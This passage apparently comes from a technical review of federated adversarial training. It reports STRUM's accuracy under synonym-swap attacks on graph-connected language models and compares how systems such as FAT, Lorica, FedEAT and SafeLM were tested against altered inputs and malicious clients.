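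The table gives percent accuracy for LLaGA and GraphPrompter, two ways of connecting the graph to the language model. Each cell lists the accuracy of an undefended model without an attack, the same model under attack, and STRUM under attack.

| Dataset | LLaGA | GraphPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 81.8 / 57.3 / 81.5 | 65.7 / 51.9 / 61.5 |
| PubMed (papers) | 86.2 / 48.6 / 84.5 | 91.3 / 67.5 / 89.1 |
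| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 62.6 / 41.7 / 60.2 | 61.2 / 39.4 / 60.2 |
| Amazon computers | 70.8 / 50.4 / 68.7 | 71.5 / 53.8 / 67.2 |
| Amazon sports | 80.3 / 64.9 / 78.5 | 72.0 / 51.9 / 67.8 |

In every case, STRUM came within 5 points of the unattacked accuracy and beat the three existing defences. Shi and colleagues do not give its accuracy on unaltered data, so it is unclear how much accuracy it loses there in exchange for this robustness. Their text gives 93.1% for STRUM on PubMed with LLaGA, but the table gives 84.5%.

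An ablation on LLaGA tested the two kinds of local training separately and together. On PubMed, perturbing the feature vectors alone raised accuracy under attack by 7.8 points, training on swapped words alone raised it by 28.6, and combining them raised it by 35.9. Training on swapped words also helped more than perturbing the vectors on Cora and ogbn-arxiv. This fits the results of *MixAT*, where perturbed embeddings worked best in combination with real rewordings. But the test attack also swapped synonyms, so it was very similar to the text training.

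STRUM's experiments don't compare its weighting rule with ordinary averaging, and none includes a client that corrupts its update. The malicious clients described in the paper only craft altered inputs for the finished model. The server merged only five clients' models, and only once. The experiments therefore provide evidence only about STRUM's local adversarial training.

### Which systems faced both attackers

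Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lorica* that most work on federated adversarial training assumes honest clients. Their system adversarially fine-tunes image transformers on 15 clients, with LoRA's $A$ matrices frozen. The server groups similar updates, finds the coordinate-wise median of each group and drops updates unusually far from it. Each client keeps a private final layer suited to its own data.

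Lorica was tested with 5% to 15% of clients malicious, on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It did better on both than an earlier version of the system with a median or trimmed mean added, particularly as the malicious share grew. This was a mild test, because 15% of 15 clients is only about two. In a trial run with one malicious client, that client's update overlapped with those of honest clients whose data were unusual. The geometric median faces the same difficulty.

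| System | Model | Altered inputs | Clients that corrupt training | Both in one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | small image classifiers | yes | 24% or 47% | yes |
| Lorica | image transformers | yes | 5–15% | yes |
| FedEAT | chat models | yes | none | no |
| SafeLM | language model; network-traffic classifier | yes | 5–20% | none reported |
| STRUM | language model with a graph | yes | none | no |

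Only the two image systems measured robustness to altered inputs while malicious clients were interfering with training. FAT's MNIST results show why robustness needs to be tested with malicious clients present. Under the trimmed mean, clean accuracy was 94.0% with these clients present. Robustness was 92.8% without them, but at most 46.2% with them.
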